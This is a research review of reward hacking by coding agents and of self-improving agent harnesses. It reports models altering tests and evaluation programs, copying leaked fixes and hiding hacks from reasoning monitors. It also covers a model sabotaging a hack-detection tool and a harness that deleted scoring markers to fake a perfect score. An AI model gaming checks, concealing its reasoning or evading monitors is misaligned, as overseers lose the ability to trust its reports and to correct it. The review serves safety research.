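Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, measured how often tests accept wrong code. A language model tried to write patches that would pass the tests of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks without solving the tasks. Rajan then ran each passing patch and the developer's fix on the same inputs and compared their behavior. Claude Sonnet 4 found a passing patch that behaved differently from the fix for 22.4% of the tasks, and the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 found one for 57.8%. Some of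 these differences may be harmless, but in 21.8% of the tasks, Sonnet 5.5's patch differed from the fix on a case that the bug report describes.

Those figures come from models instructed to look for loopholes. Rajan also examined 873 attempts from a set that other researchers used to train a coding agent. All had passed their tests with patches that differed from the reference fix. On a case described in the bug report, 19.4% behaved differently from the reference, and a language model judged 6.9% to be wrong fixes. The wrong fixes include both accidents, such as loading only 400 of a library's 589 components, and special-casing, such as recognizing the test's inputs and returning stored answers.

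Such tests are hard to repair automatically. When language models wrote new tests to block the wrong patches, 61.9% of the new tests also rejected the correct patch. Running every new test on both the wrong patch and the correct one solves this problem, and Rajan obtained working tests for 290 of 324 wrong patches in one training set.

Faulty tests do not always do much damage. Rajan cites an experiment that trained models with GRPO on short Python problems, where weak and strengthened tests led to final scores only 0.20 points apart. But they can lead agents to cheat. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking, includes a few problems whose tests contradict the task description or require an arbitrary answer that the description does not mention. Agents cheated much more often on these problems, where an honest solution would usually fail.

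### Qwen's monitoring experiment

The Qwen team first removed known leaks from its training tasks and cut off network access where a task didn't need it. It also used a language model to screen the tasks for unclear instructions and for tests that didn't match the instructions. Training on the screened tasks improved scores on two of three benchmarks and left the third about the same.

The team then reviewed how its agent, a version of Qwen-Turbo, behaved on the training tasks. Overall, 59.99% of attempts passed. The table lists some of the suspicious behaviours, and one attempt can show several.

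| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Pass rate when present |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieving a leaked solution | 4.32% | 72.34% |
| Looking up a fix from outside | 7.03% | 61.69% |
| Fitting the code to visible tests | 30.00% | 51.62% |
| Altering tests | 3.69% | 47.29% |
| Altering the evaluation program | 8.25% | 41.47% |

The Qwen team concludes that cleaning the environments removed much of the benefit of altering tests, while retrieving solutions still helped agents. However, a below-average pass rate doesn't prove that a behaviour is useless to the agent, because agents may cheat mainly on hard tasks, where they would otherwise pass even less often.

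To discourage the behaviours that still earned rewards, the team added a monitor to the training program. It records the agent's commands, network use, file changes and final patch, and compares them with a list of patterns that suggest the agent obtained the answer improperly. When an attempt matches a high-risk pattern, a penalty reduces the reward for the tokens involved. After each stage of training, a reviewing agent examines a sample of new attempts, mostly ones that passed or that triggered the monitor. The team adds any recurring new shortcut to the list before training continues.

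In the results, a hacked success is an attempt that passes the tests and triggers the monitor. A clean success passes without triggering it.

| Benchmark | Clean successes: without → with monitor | Hacked successes: without → with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 36.49% → 64.98% | 41.35% → 0.70% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 50.73% → 66.33% | 23.76% → 0.84% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 33.43% → 50.27% | 20.61% → 0.13% |
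| Average | 40.22% → 60.53% | 28.57% → 0.56% |

The share of attempts that triggered the monitor, whether or not they passed, fell from 37.76% to 1.31%. In the run without the monitor, clean successes dropped sharply late in training, although the ordinary pass rate could stay high, so test results alone would not have revealed the decline.

With monitoring, the ordinary pass rate, which counts both clean and hacked successes, fell from 68.8% to 61.1%. Hacked successes fell by 28 points and clean ones rose by 20, so the agent could apparently solve many of these tasks legitimately once hacking was no longer rewarded.

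### What counts as clean

The same monitor was used to train the agent and to evaluate it. If the agent learned a shortcut that the monitor doesn't detect, the evaluation would count the resulting successes as legitimate. Training even favors such shortcuts, because it reduces the reward only for shortcuts the monitor detects.

The Qwen team's patterns mostly concern how the agent obtains information, so the monitor may be weaker against special-casing. It would also have difficulty with an agent that remembers the published fix from earlier training, because there would be no suspicious action to record. The monitor could wrongly flag honest work too, since looking at a project's past changes is often a normal part of debugging. Every honest success it flags makes the unmonitored agent look worse.

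The regular reviews reduce the first risk, but they examine only a sample and depend on another model's judgment. A stronger test would use an auditor that played no part in training to review both agents' attempts, and would run their patches on extra tests. Given the large drop in hacked successes, the monitor almost certainly suppressed the behaviours it checked for. It is less certain how much of the 20-point rise reflects honest work.

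### Looking for leaks before training

Xiaomi did more of this work before training began. According to *MiMo-V2.6*, a coding agent attempted each task four times. An auditing agent then worked out what a correct solution required and judged every attempt against that standard. The tests seemed incomplete if they passed an attempt the auditor considered wrong, and too strict if they failed one it considered right.

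A separate "hack agent" then tried to cheat in the prepared environments. It found many exploits that Xiaomi had never seen during training. The team closed them and ran the agent again, and repeated this until the agent could no longer find a successful exploit in any environment. Xiaomi also collected cases where its model cheated, had the model correct its reasoning and continue honestly, and included the corrected versions in an earlier stage of training.

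During reinforcement learning, Xiaomi's quality grader cancels the reward for a copied answer before the program calculates the group's advantages. Suppose two of four attempts pass, and one of those two copied its answer. Cancelling its reward changes the copied attempt's advantage from +0.5 to −0.25 and raises the other passing attempt's from +0.5 to +0.75, so training discourages copying and gives more credit to the attempt that passed without it.

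The grader confirmed cheating in less than 2% of attempts throughout the main training run, but it could have missed other cases. The environments may also have leaked answers. In 2026, the evaluation company Vals AI published a post whose title begins "Two-Thirds of MiMo v2.6's Coding Tasks Leak the Answer". If this is true of the tasks used in training, the hack agent missed many leaks.

### How often current models cheat

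Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, tested whether models look for leaked answers when there are none to find. Nine models attempted 20 tasks from three large open-source projects, three times each. The models had no network access and could read the project but not change it. Gui had also removed every trace of the later fix.

Nearly every model tried to find the answer anyway, usually after an honest attempt had stalled. Some models searched more and more widely when they found nothing in the obvious places. One wrote in its reasoning that it was probably in a benchmark and that the answer might still be on the machine. Only two tasks drew no such attempts, and both were easy: correcting an email address and adding a label for a file type. Claude Opus 4.8 was the exception, as Gui's criteria flagged it on only one task, where the flagged actions were a reasonable part of the work.

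MiMo-V2.6-Flash searched for leaked answers on at least three of the tasks, despite Xiaomi's precautions. Gui's result is compatible with Xiaomi's because Gui counted attempts that could not succeed, while Xiaomi counted confirmed cheating in its own environments. Together, the results suggest that Xiaomi's training did not remove the model's tendency to search for leaked answers.

Gui argues that models learned this shortcut in training environments that leaked answers. That is plausible, but the study did not compare models before and after such training. Its definition of cheating also includes wide searches of the machine, some of which could be honest attempts to find related source code.

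Results differ when agents can look up the answers. Cursor had a language model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 without telling it which had passed, and the reviewer found cases where the agent had retrieved a known answer. Gui reports that Cursor found one leading model got most of its successes by retrieving the existing fix. The score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0% when the model lost access to the web and to later versions of the project. Some of that drop may come from losing legitimate help, such as online documentation.

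Models also vary widely in how often they look for answers. On the ten tasks that Gui took from the FFmpeg and LLVM projects, the study's criteria flagged MiniMax-M3.1-Flash on nine, Kimi K3 on four and Kimi K2.7 on one, the same task as Claude Opus 4.8. The two Kimi models show that the tendency can differ even within one company. These counts can't be compared with the percentages from Qwen or Xiaomi, because each group uses its own tasks and definition of cheating.

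### MONA: keeping later rewards away from earlier steps

Monitors and audits help only when they detect an exploit. MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval), introduced by Farquhar and colleagues in 2025, aims to prevent multi-step exploits even when nobody has recognized them. In these exploits, an early action sets up a reward that arrives later.

Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with all the rewards that follow it. MONA credits it only with its immediate reward and an overseer's approval:

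$$G_t^{\text{ordinary}} = r_t + r_{t+1} + \cdots + r_T, \qquad G_t^{\text{MONA}} = r_t + a_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $a_t$ is the approval, which reflects how useful the overseer (a person or a model) predicts the action will be for later steps. The approval has to be based on this prediction because, if it depended on how the attempt turned out, later rewards would influence the earlier step again.

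In the coding experiment, a language model reads a description of a function, writes tests for it, and then writes the function. The final reward depends on whether the function passes the model's own tests, so the model can cheat by writing easy tests.

In a hypothetical example, the model's function passes thorough tests 50% of the time and trivial tests 95% of the time. An overseer gives thorough tests an approval of 0.8 and trivial ones 0.2.

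| Tests written in step 1 | Credit under ordinary training | Credit under MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.50 | 0.8 |
| Trivial | 0.95 | 0.2 |

Ordinary training reinforces the trivial tests because they lead to a higher reward in step 2. Under MONA, that reward affects only how the model learns to write the function. Farquhar and colleagues found that, with ordinary training, the model learned to write easier tests, and its measured reward rose even though its functions did not improve at the real task. With MONA, the model did not learn the exploit, and its functions were correct more often, although its measured reward was lower.

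MONA's drawback is that an agent can't learn a good long-term plan unless the overseer sees the value of each step in advance. Without the overseer's approval for early steps, an agent may neglect them, as Dr. Kernel did when each turn received only its own score. An overseer could restore some of the incentive by approving a slow kernel, but only if it recognized that the design was promising.

MONA also doesn't prevent exploits that work in a single step. An agent that special-cases the tests in one edit and is immediately rewarded for passing them would still be reinforced, unless the overseer's disapproval outweighed the reward. The coding experiment had only two steps, while an agent repairing a real project may take a hundred, and the overseer would need to judge each one. It is unclear how much MONA would reduce performance on tasks of that length.

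### A penalty on written reasoning

Reading an agent's reasoning is one of the easiest ways to catch cheating, since agents often write down what they are about to do. In October 2026, Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) described a training program that had accidentally penalized an agent when its reasoning mentioned a shortcut. Cheng (2026) quotes the main findings in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

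The accident happened in a small training run that was not part of any released model. During the run, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less common in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that suggest reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the grader had no access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which supports Google's view that the penalty caused the change.

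The penalty made the model's cheating harder to see without making it less common. If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. Silent shortcuts would have risen from about 11 to 46, while openly mentioned ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80.

This can happen because the policy gradient reinforces actions that earn a reward, and a shortcut that passes the tests still earns one. The penalty applies to the words that describe the shortcut, so the model can avoid it and keep the reward by leaving those words out. Qwen's monitor records actions and patches as evidence, which an agent can't hide as easily, but the agent could still learn to cheat through different actions.

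A model's reasoning may not reveal its hacks even when training doesn't target the reasoning directly. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained four small models on contest problems with an evaluator that the models could exploit. The reward did not encourage concealment, but two of the models omitted or disguised about 30% of their confirmed hacks in their reasoning, and the other two did so for nearly all of theirs.

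### Does learned cheating spread to other behaviour?

A 2025 Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues found evidence that learning to cheat on tests can make a model less trustworthy in general. They gave a model information about ways to cheat and trained it in real Anthropic coding environments where those methods worked. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also began to behave badly in unrelated tests. It sometimes pretended to share its developers' aims and cooperated with malicious users. When asked to help build a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts.

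Ordinary safety training on chat conversations made the model behave well in chats but left much of the problem in agent tasks. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting worked better. It still cheated, but the behaviour spread far less, perhaps because cheating no longer meant breaking a rule. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) cites a later study in which training a model on documents that described cheating as acceptable did not prevent the spread, so the timing or form of the message may matter.

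Other researchers have had trouble reproducing the result. Yudelson, Ivanov and Greenblatt (2026), in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, trained two open models in exploitable coding environments and found no such spread. They report that an earlier reproduction by AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found some, but at low rates that varied a lot between training runs. Their environments were probably less realistic than Anthropic's, and the models differed too. The choice of model also seems to affect cheating itself. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, OpenAI's GPT-OSS models generalized cheating from one coding problem to others much more readily than Qwen 3 models did.

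Khursheed and colleagues asked whether training a model to have good character first would keep it from learning to cheat. They taught GPT-OSS-20B a set of rules that included never gaming an evaluation, then trained it in coding environments where cheating earned rewards. They measured cheating on tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so that only a cheating solution can pass. On one set of these tasks, the cheating rate of a model without character training rose from 3% to 38%. The models with character training also learned to cheat. Using about a quarter of each training step to continue rewarding them for following the rules in conversation did not reduce the cheating.

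Even after learning to cheat at coding, the character-trained models cheated about half as often as the other model on simple writing tasks with an obvious way to game the grade. After the coding training, all the models took harmful actions slightly more often in a simulated workplace, but severe misalignment stayed near zero. The results fit those of Yudelson and colleagues better than those of the Anthropic study, though they come from one small model in environments that all rewarded cheating.

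Character training also made some hacks harder to detect. Khursheed and colleagues gave transcripts to three monitoring models, each set to raise a false alarm on 2% of honest attempts. On software-project tasks, all three caught a smaller share of the character-trained models' hacks, seemingly because those models cheated on tasks where cheating was harder to spot.

Cheating can also spread from one agent to another. Hu and colleagues showed other models five passing programs written by an agent that had learned to cheat, then gave them new problems. In the most successful case, Claude Opus 4.7 adopted the exploit in 73.6% of its programs, the newer Claude Opus 5 in 15.7% and GPT-5.5 in 0.2%. The exploit resembled ordinary testing code, which may have made it look legitimate. Having the same agent or a separate one review the code reduced hacks, but the separate reviewers also rejected some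 genuine solutions. Cheating can spread this way without changing a model's weights, so it could affect any team that lets agents reuse each other's code.

### Does every fixed reward eventually fail?

The Qwen team claims that no fixed reward stays effective as a policy improves, and several findings suggest the same. Rajan's stronger attacker found loopholes in more than twice as many tasks as the weaker one, although the tests were the same. Xiaomi's hack agent found new exploits after each round of repairs. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI September 2026* (2026) notes that when the Qwen team blocked certain actions, agents tried to reach the same goal by other means.

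Qwen's experiment compares training without a monitor to training with one that the team kept updating, so it does not test the claim directly. A third run, with the monitor frozen at the start, would show whether the updates were necessary. The team also appeals to Rice's theorem, which implies that no program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it behaves as intended. But a verifier for one task doesn't have to decide every case. It can reject any solution it can't check, although this means rejecting some good ones.

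Some fixed graders have worked well so far. Rajan had an agent try to cheat on 61 automatically graded scientific tasks, and it failed on all of them. On DeepSWE, a model given one attempt per task found wrong patches that passed for 9 of 112 tasks. But only 12 of 1,344 passing patches from the public leaderboard looked wrong to a reviewing model. More capable models also don't necessarily cheat more. Hu and colleagues describe GPT-5.5 as a strong model, yet it almost never adopted the exploit in their experiment.

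The evidence therefore supports the weaker claim that a test suite adequate for one model may not be adequate for a stronger one. Developers should recheck the suite before each major training run and keep reviewing the model's attempts during the run. How often the checks need updating probably depends on how completely the tests specify the task and how much else the agent can access while it works.

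## Can a coding agent improve by rewriting its own program?

A coding agent can raise its benchmark scores by rewriting its own harness, and several systems have done so since 2025. The gains were largest when the starting harness was crude. The clearest comparisons suggest that the rewritten harnesses performed about as well as good ones written by people.

### A search over programs

These systems keep the model's weights fixed and change only the harness, which the agent can edit like any other software. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from training the model and describes harness changes as usually faster and easier to reverse. The systems use benchmark scores only to choose which version of the program to edit next and which to keep. They use no policy gradient, so this is a search over programs, not reinforcement learning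 of the model.

Two of the systems take their names from the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that Jürgen Schmidhuber described in 2003 in *Goedel Machines*. It rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Nobody can supply such a proof for a coding agent, since the value of a new tool depends on how the model happens to use it. The practical systems test each change instead:

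1. Choose a parent from the stored versions of the agent.
2. Diagnose its weaknesses from the logs of its benchmark attempts.
3. Propose one general improvement, and have the parent make it in a copy of its own code.
4. Test the new version on benchmark tasks.
5. Store the new version with its score.
6. Repeat until the budget runs out, then return the best version.

In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's o1 model writes the diagnosis as a bug report, which the parent then handles like any other coding task. The starting agent had a command line and an editing tool that could only overwrite whole files. To fix the date bug, it would have had to rewrite all of `reader.py` to change one line, or find a command that made the edit. One later version gained a tool that replaces a given piece of text, but makes no change if the text is missing or appears more than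 once. Many further versions built on that one.

The agent can't change everything. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the rule for choosing parents and the archive of versions stay fixed.

### Which version to edit next

The Self-Improving Coding Agent, or SICA, always uses the best version so far. Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, define "best" by a mixture of success, cost and speed:

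$$U = 0.5\,p + 0.25\left(1 - \min\left(1, \tfrac{c}{10}\right)\right) + 0.25\left(1 - \min\left(1, \tfrac{t}{300}\right)\right)$$

Here $p$ is the benchmark score from 0 to 1, $c$ is the cost in dollars and $t$ is the time in seconds. A task solved for $2 in 150 seconds scores 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.125 = 0.825. Running out of time halves the total. Robeyns and colleagues found that early ideas strongly influenced later ones, so a poor first idea could lower the quality of a whole run.

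The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps a branching archive and can return to almost any version in it. The chance of choosing version $i$ is proportional to

$$w_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(\alpha_i - 0.5)}} \times \frac{1}{1 + n_i}$$

where $\alpha_i$ is its score and $n_i$ is the number of its children that can still edit code. A version that scores 50% and has four such children gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. One that scores 40% and has no children gets 0.27, so the search is more likely to try the weaker but unexplored version. In the main run, the best agent's ancestors included two versions that had scored below their own parents.

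The Huxley-Gödel Machine judges a version by its whole family. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, add up the passed and failed tests of a version and all its descendants:

$$\widehat{\text{CMP}}(a) = \frac{\text{passes in } a\text{'s family}}{\text{passes} + \text{failures in } a\text{'s family}}$$

Suppose version X passed 6 of 10 tasks and its descendants passed 8 of 30, while version Y passed 4 of 10 and its descendants passed 20 of 30. Counting the descendants' results, X's estimated success rate is 14/40, or 35%, and Y's is 24/40, or 60%. SICA would choose X if cost and speed were equal, but the Huxley-Gödel Machine favours Y. It then draws a random plausible success rate for each version and edits the one with the highest draw, so versions with few tests still have a chance of being chosen.

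The system also tests versions on one task at a time, so it can stop testing a version that keeps failing. It adds a new version only when the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of versions. After 800 tests, this allows about 55 versions.

Wang and colleagues tested the idea by measuring how well each system's estimate predicted the best score among a version's descendants. On SWE-bench Verified tasks, with more weight given to versions with more tests, the correlation was 0.78 for the family estimate, 0.44 for SICA's and 0.29 for the Darwin Gödel Machine's. Without the weighting, the family estimate's lead was much smaller, at 0.51 compared with 0.44 for SICA's and 0.41 for the Darwin Gödel Machine's. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the family estimate was well ahead with or without the weighting.

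### The 2025 results

All the scores below are on tasks from SWE-bench Verified.

| System | Model attempting the tasks | Tasks | Length and cost of the search | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with o3-mini for some reasoning | 50 | 15 iterations, about $7,000 | 17% → 53% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60, or 200 for the strongest versions | 80 iterations, about $22,000 | 20% → 50% |
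| Huxley-Gödel Machine | GPT-5 mini, with GPT-5 making the edits | 60 | 800 tests, 517 CPU-hours | 40% → 56.7% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine, larger run | GPT-5 mini | 500 | 8,000 tests | 53.2% → 61.4% |

SICA's score rose unevenly. It was 47% at iteration 9, 27% at iteration 13 and 53% at iteration 14. Some of these changes reflect real differences between versions, but with 50 tasks, luck also affects the scores. If ten versions each had a 40% chance of solving any task, the best of the ten would still score about 51% on average. The effect is smaller on real benchmarks because an agent solves some tasks every time and others never. *SEAR* (2026) cites a study that attributed a substantial share of apparent self-improvement in such agents to luck.

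The Darwin Gödel Machine's Polyglot run shows that scores can shrink on a larger sample. Its score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the small set of tasks that guided the search. On the full benchmark, the same agent scored 30.7%, up from 14.2%, which is still a large gain but about a third smaller.

Robeyns and colleagues say SICA's five-minute limit on each task may also have made its starting score lower than one would expect from the model. Much of the early improvement came from faster editing and lower cost. On contest-style programming problems the score rose only from 65% to 71%, and a separate run on maths and science questions showed little gain. The starting agent averaged 76% on those questions, although o3-mini alone scored 87% and 79% on the two sets at its highest reasoning setting. Later versions added steps to encourage reasoning, which may have interrupted a model that already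 reasoned well.

Wang and colleagues compared all three systems from the same starting agent, with up to 800 tests each, though SICA's run hit repeated errors after 360. The starting agent solved 24 of the 60 tasks, SICA's best version 30, the Darwin Gödel Machine's 32 and the Huxley-Gödel Machine's 34. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's two-task lead is weak evidence that its search is better. The difference in computing time is clearer, since the Darwin Gödel Machine used 1,231 CPU-hours, more than twice as many as the Huxley-Gödel Machine.

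In August 2026, Liu, Liu and colleagues reported in *Mendel Gödel Machine* that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a small open model, solved 68.3% of the 60-task set before any search began. That is higher than the final score of any of the three systems in 2025.

### Does the improver have to improve?

The argument for self-improvement is that a better coding agent should also be better at editing its own code, so each gain should make the next one easier. Zhang and colleagues tested this by having the starting agent make every edit, and also tested simpler ways of choosing the parent agent for each new version.

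| Version of the search | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full Darwin Gödel Machine | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always edits the best version, as SICA does | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Always edits the latest working version | 23.0% | 14.0% |

With a fixed improver, the search achieved nearly two-thirds of the full system's gain on SWE-bench Verified. Without an archive, it achieved almost nothing, because one bad edit made all later edits harder. Of the agents the full system generated, 51.3% could still edit code, compared with 32.5% in each of the other two runs.

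However, the comparison favours the full system, which cost about $22,000 to run on SWE-bench Verified, while the fixed-improver run and the run without an archive cost about $10,000 each. Zhang and colleagues repeated the full search three times on Polyglot and got similar scores, averaging 40.7%, but that doesn't show how much the simpler versions' scores would vary.

*SelfSearch* (2026) found a much smaller effect in another system. Keeping the improver fixed lowered the average score on SWE-bench Verified by 1.7 points with a GPT model and 2.9 with a DeepSeek model. Removing the records of earlier rounds of editing lowered it by about as much. Most of these gains don't require compounding, perhaps because newer models already edit code well enough with a simple harness that a better one helps them little as improvers.

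### Making tools during a task

*Live-SWE-agent* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) skips the search and starts with mini-SWE-agent, a human-written harness of about 100 lines that gives the model only a command line. It adds instructions for writing custom tools, which are ordinary scripts, and a reminder after every step to consider whether a new tool would help. The rest of the harness doesn't change.

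Some of the tools are general, such as one that edits files and warns the agent if the text to be replaced is missing. The standard `sed` command reports success in that case, even though it changes nothing. Other tools suit a single task, such as a script the agent wrote for a library-catalogue project to display records from a specialized file format.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Live-SWE-agent | Cost per task |
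|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 59.8% | 63.0% | $0.04 → $0.05 |
| GPT-5 | 65.0% | 68.4% | $0.28 → $0.27 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 70.6% | 75.4% | $0.56 → $0.68 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | 77.4% | $0.46 → $0.48 |

The table covers all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The gains are small but consistent and cost little. On SWE-bench Pro, Live-SWE-agent with Claude 4.5 Sonnet solved 45.8% of tasks, compared with 43.6% for SWE-agent, a human-written harness of nearly 7,000 lines.

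An ablation on 50 tasks suggests that the reminders help. Claude 4.5 Sonnet solved 62% without custom tools, 64% with only the initial instructions, and 76% with both the instructions and the reminders. The total gain of 14 points is about three times the gain on all 500 tasks, so small samples can be misleading here too.

Weak models may be worse off. On the same 50 tasks, GPT-5 nano fell from 44% to 14% because it misunderstood what the tools were for and often got stuck in a loop. Live-SWE-agent discards its tools after each task, so it adapts to each task but doesn't accumulate improvements. Xia and colleagues suggest saving useful tools for later tasks.

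### New tasks and other models

A harness that has learned something general should also help on unfamiliar benchmarks and with other models. The evidence is mixed.

| Search and benchmark that guided it | Test | Starting harness | Rewritten harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin, SWE-bench Verified | Same benchmark, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Darwin, SWE-bench Verified | Same benchmark, o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
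| Darwin, SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Darwin, Polyglot | SWE-bench Verified | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| Darwin, Polyglot | Same benchmark, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Darwin, Polyglot | Same benchmark, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |
| Huxley, Polyglot | SWE-bench Pro | 16.7% | 13.3% |
| Huxley, Polyglot | SWE-bench Multilingual | 41.7% | 43.3% |
| Huxley, SWE-bench Verified | Same benchmark, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.0% | 70.0% |

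The last three rows come from Liu and colleagues, who reran the Huxley-Gödel Machine with the Qwen model. The drop on SWE-bench Pro is small enough to be due to chance, but there is no sign of a gain.

The Darwin Gödel Machine's Polyglot search used o3-mini to attempt the tasks. The rewritten harness more than doubled o3-mini's score but raised the scores of the two Claude models by only about one point each. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 32.0% with the starting harness, more than o3-mini scored with the rewritten one. The search therefore seems to have fixed problems that o3-mini had but the Claude models mostly didn't.

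The harness from the SWE-bench search transferred better. On Polyglot, it nearly matched the harness built for that benchmark, perhaps because precise file editing is useful for almost any coding task. *RSIGym* (2026), which also studies agents that train their own weights, found that harness improvements mostly addressed recurring failures in carrying out tasks, and that different agents fixed similar failures.

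Tests with a new model on the same benchmark do not show whether the search overfitted to that benchmark's tasks. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the diagnosing model saw the benchmark's hidden tests, so its suggestions may have leaked information about them. Zhang and colleagues asked the model for general improvements, and found no hard-coded answers when they inspected the edits and logs.

A better diagnosis may produce more general edits. Liu and colleagues' Mendel Gödel Machine can examine a single failure, look for a pattern across one version's attempts at several tasks, or compare two versions' attempts at the same task. It raised the Polyglot score from 50.8% to 93.2%, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 77.9% with the same number of tests and edits. The resulting harness scored 26.7% on SWE-bench Pro and 55.0% on SWE-bench Multilingual, 10.0 and 13.3 points above the starting harness.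 Liu and colleagues ran few independent searches, so it is unclear how reliably the method produces such results.

Wang, Qian and colleagues' *AgentSWE* (2026) was a stricter test, and the results were poor. Five models each tried to improve working agents for five benchmarks, with feedback only on a visible set of cases. On held-out cases, only 13 of the 25 results beat the starting agent. No model closed more than 5% of the gap to a perfect score on average, which for an agent starting at 40 out of 100 would mean a rise to 43 at most. The models edited other agents' harnesses, not their own, but the work is much the same. *Beneath the Surface* (2026), which repeatedly compared rewritten agents with their starting versions, also found a gap between benchmark gains and practical usefulness.

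### The same budget without a search

A rewritten harness can score higher just by using more compute on each task. Some agents produced by the Darwin Gödel Machine make several attempts at a task and have a model pick the best. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the better agents cost more to run, although some expensive ones did badly. *Measure Then Revise* (2026) lists unmeasured increases in compute among the known pitfalls in evaluating such systems.

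The fairest baseline would give the starting agent the same budget per task, with several attempts and the same method of choosing between them. The main comparisons instead match the number of iterations, in Zhang and colleagues' ablations, or the maximum number of tests, in the comparison of the three systems.

Extra spending probably doesn't explain the largest gains. The version of SICA that scored 53% cost an average of $2.20 per problem across all its benchmarks, compared with $1.91 at the start. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a review, describes a comparison of 34 ways to use more compute when answering, such as taking a majority vote. The largest gain was 7.1 points, and it used about 20 times the compute. That comparison did not involve these coding agents, but it would be surprising if repeated attempts alone raised a score by 30 points or more. Extra compute is a more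 plausible explanation for the gains of 5 to 10 points in more recent experiments.

The search also costs money. At Zhang and colleagues' estimate of $350 for 60 tasks, the $22,000 cost of the search would pay for about seven attempts at every task in SWE-bench Verified. The search could still be worth the price if people then used the harness for many thousands of tasks.

### Compared with harnesses written by people

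Zhang and colleagues began with a very simple agent so that any improvement would be easy to see. Starting with a simple agent also means that a search can gain many points by rediscovering what human developers already know. After 80 iterations, their best agent was comparable to the best open-source, human-written agent whose SWE-bench results the benchmark's team had reproduced.

The larger Huxley-Gödel run allows a closer estimate because others have tested the same model, GPT-5 mini, on the same 500 tasks. The search raised the score from 53.2% to 61.4%. The 100-line mini-SWE-agent scored 59.8% without a search. About four-fifths of the 8.2-point gain therefore matched what a short, existing human-written harness achieved, and the other 1.6 points went beyond it. Live-SWE-agent scored 63.0%, also without a search. The cost limits may have differed, so the exact shares are uncertain.

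Results were similar on unseen tasks. Wang and colleagues tested their best agent on the 207 SWE-bench Lite tasks that don't appear in SWE-bench Verified. It solved 40.1%, up from 34.8% for the starting agent. The human-written SWE-agent solved 39.6% with the same model, one task fewer than the best agent.

The one clearer win over a human-written harness came on Polyglot, where the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent far outperformed Aider, whose developers had tested it against that benchmark for over a year. Even matching a human-written harness automatically is useful, particularly for a new model or an unusual task that nobody has yet designed a harness for.

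### A perfect score from deleted markers

The Darwin Gödel Machine also produced a case of reward hacking, although it trained no weights. With very long inputs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote a tool call and its result as plain text without running the tool. In one example, it reported passing six tests it had not run.

Zhang and colleagues used the search to look for a way to stop the model from imitating tool calls. The harness added special markers to its log whenever a tool actually ran. If the model's own text contained these markers, the scoring program counted it as an imitated tool call. Averaged over three tasks, a version could score up to 1 point for avoiding imitation, or up to 2 if it also used tools in every call to the model.

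Over 150 iterations, one version reached 1.67 by legitimate means, after its ancestors had tried methods such as removing invented tool results from the output. Another version got a perfect 2.0 after two edits by deleting the code that added the markers, despite instructions not to change them. The scoring program could then no longer detect invented tool calls, even if they continued.

Zhang and colleagues had hidden the scoring functions from the agent, and report that such cheating was more common when the agent could see them. Hiding them didn't prevent it because the score depended on logs that the agent's own code produced. This kind of search needs evidence from outside the code the agent can edit, such as a record of commands kept by the container. Otherwise the search may select a version that disabled the check, and later versions will inherit the change.

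## Can a coding agent improve its own training?

Coding agents can already do parts of their own training. They can write their own practice tasks, redesign their harness between rounds of weight updates, and choose experiments in AI research. The first two have raised scores on SWE-bench Verified by about 4 to 10 points. But in the experiments that ran several rounds, later rounds added less than earlier ones, and people still supplied the tests, goals and compute.

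### Planting bugs and repairing them

Most training tasks for coding agents begin with a bug report and a test that people wrote. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) removes the need for bug reports. Its method, SSR, gives the model only a container holding a project's code and the libraries it depends on. Under different instructions, the same model plants a bug as the injector and tries to repair one as the solver.

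In the date project, the injector would work out how to run the tests, then delete the code in `reader.py` that handles day-first dates. To hide the damage, it would also delete the test that reads "25/12/2026". The solver would then receive the damaged project and the deleted test, with instructions to make that test pass without breaking the others.

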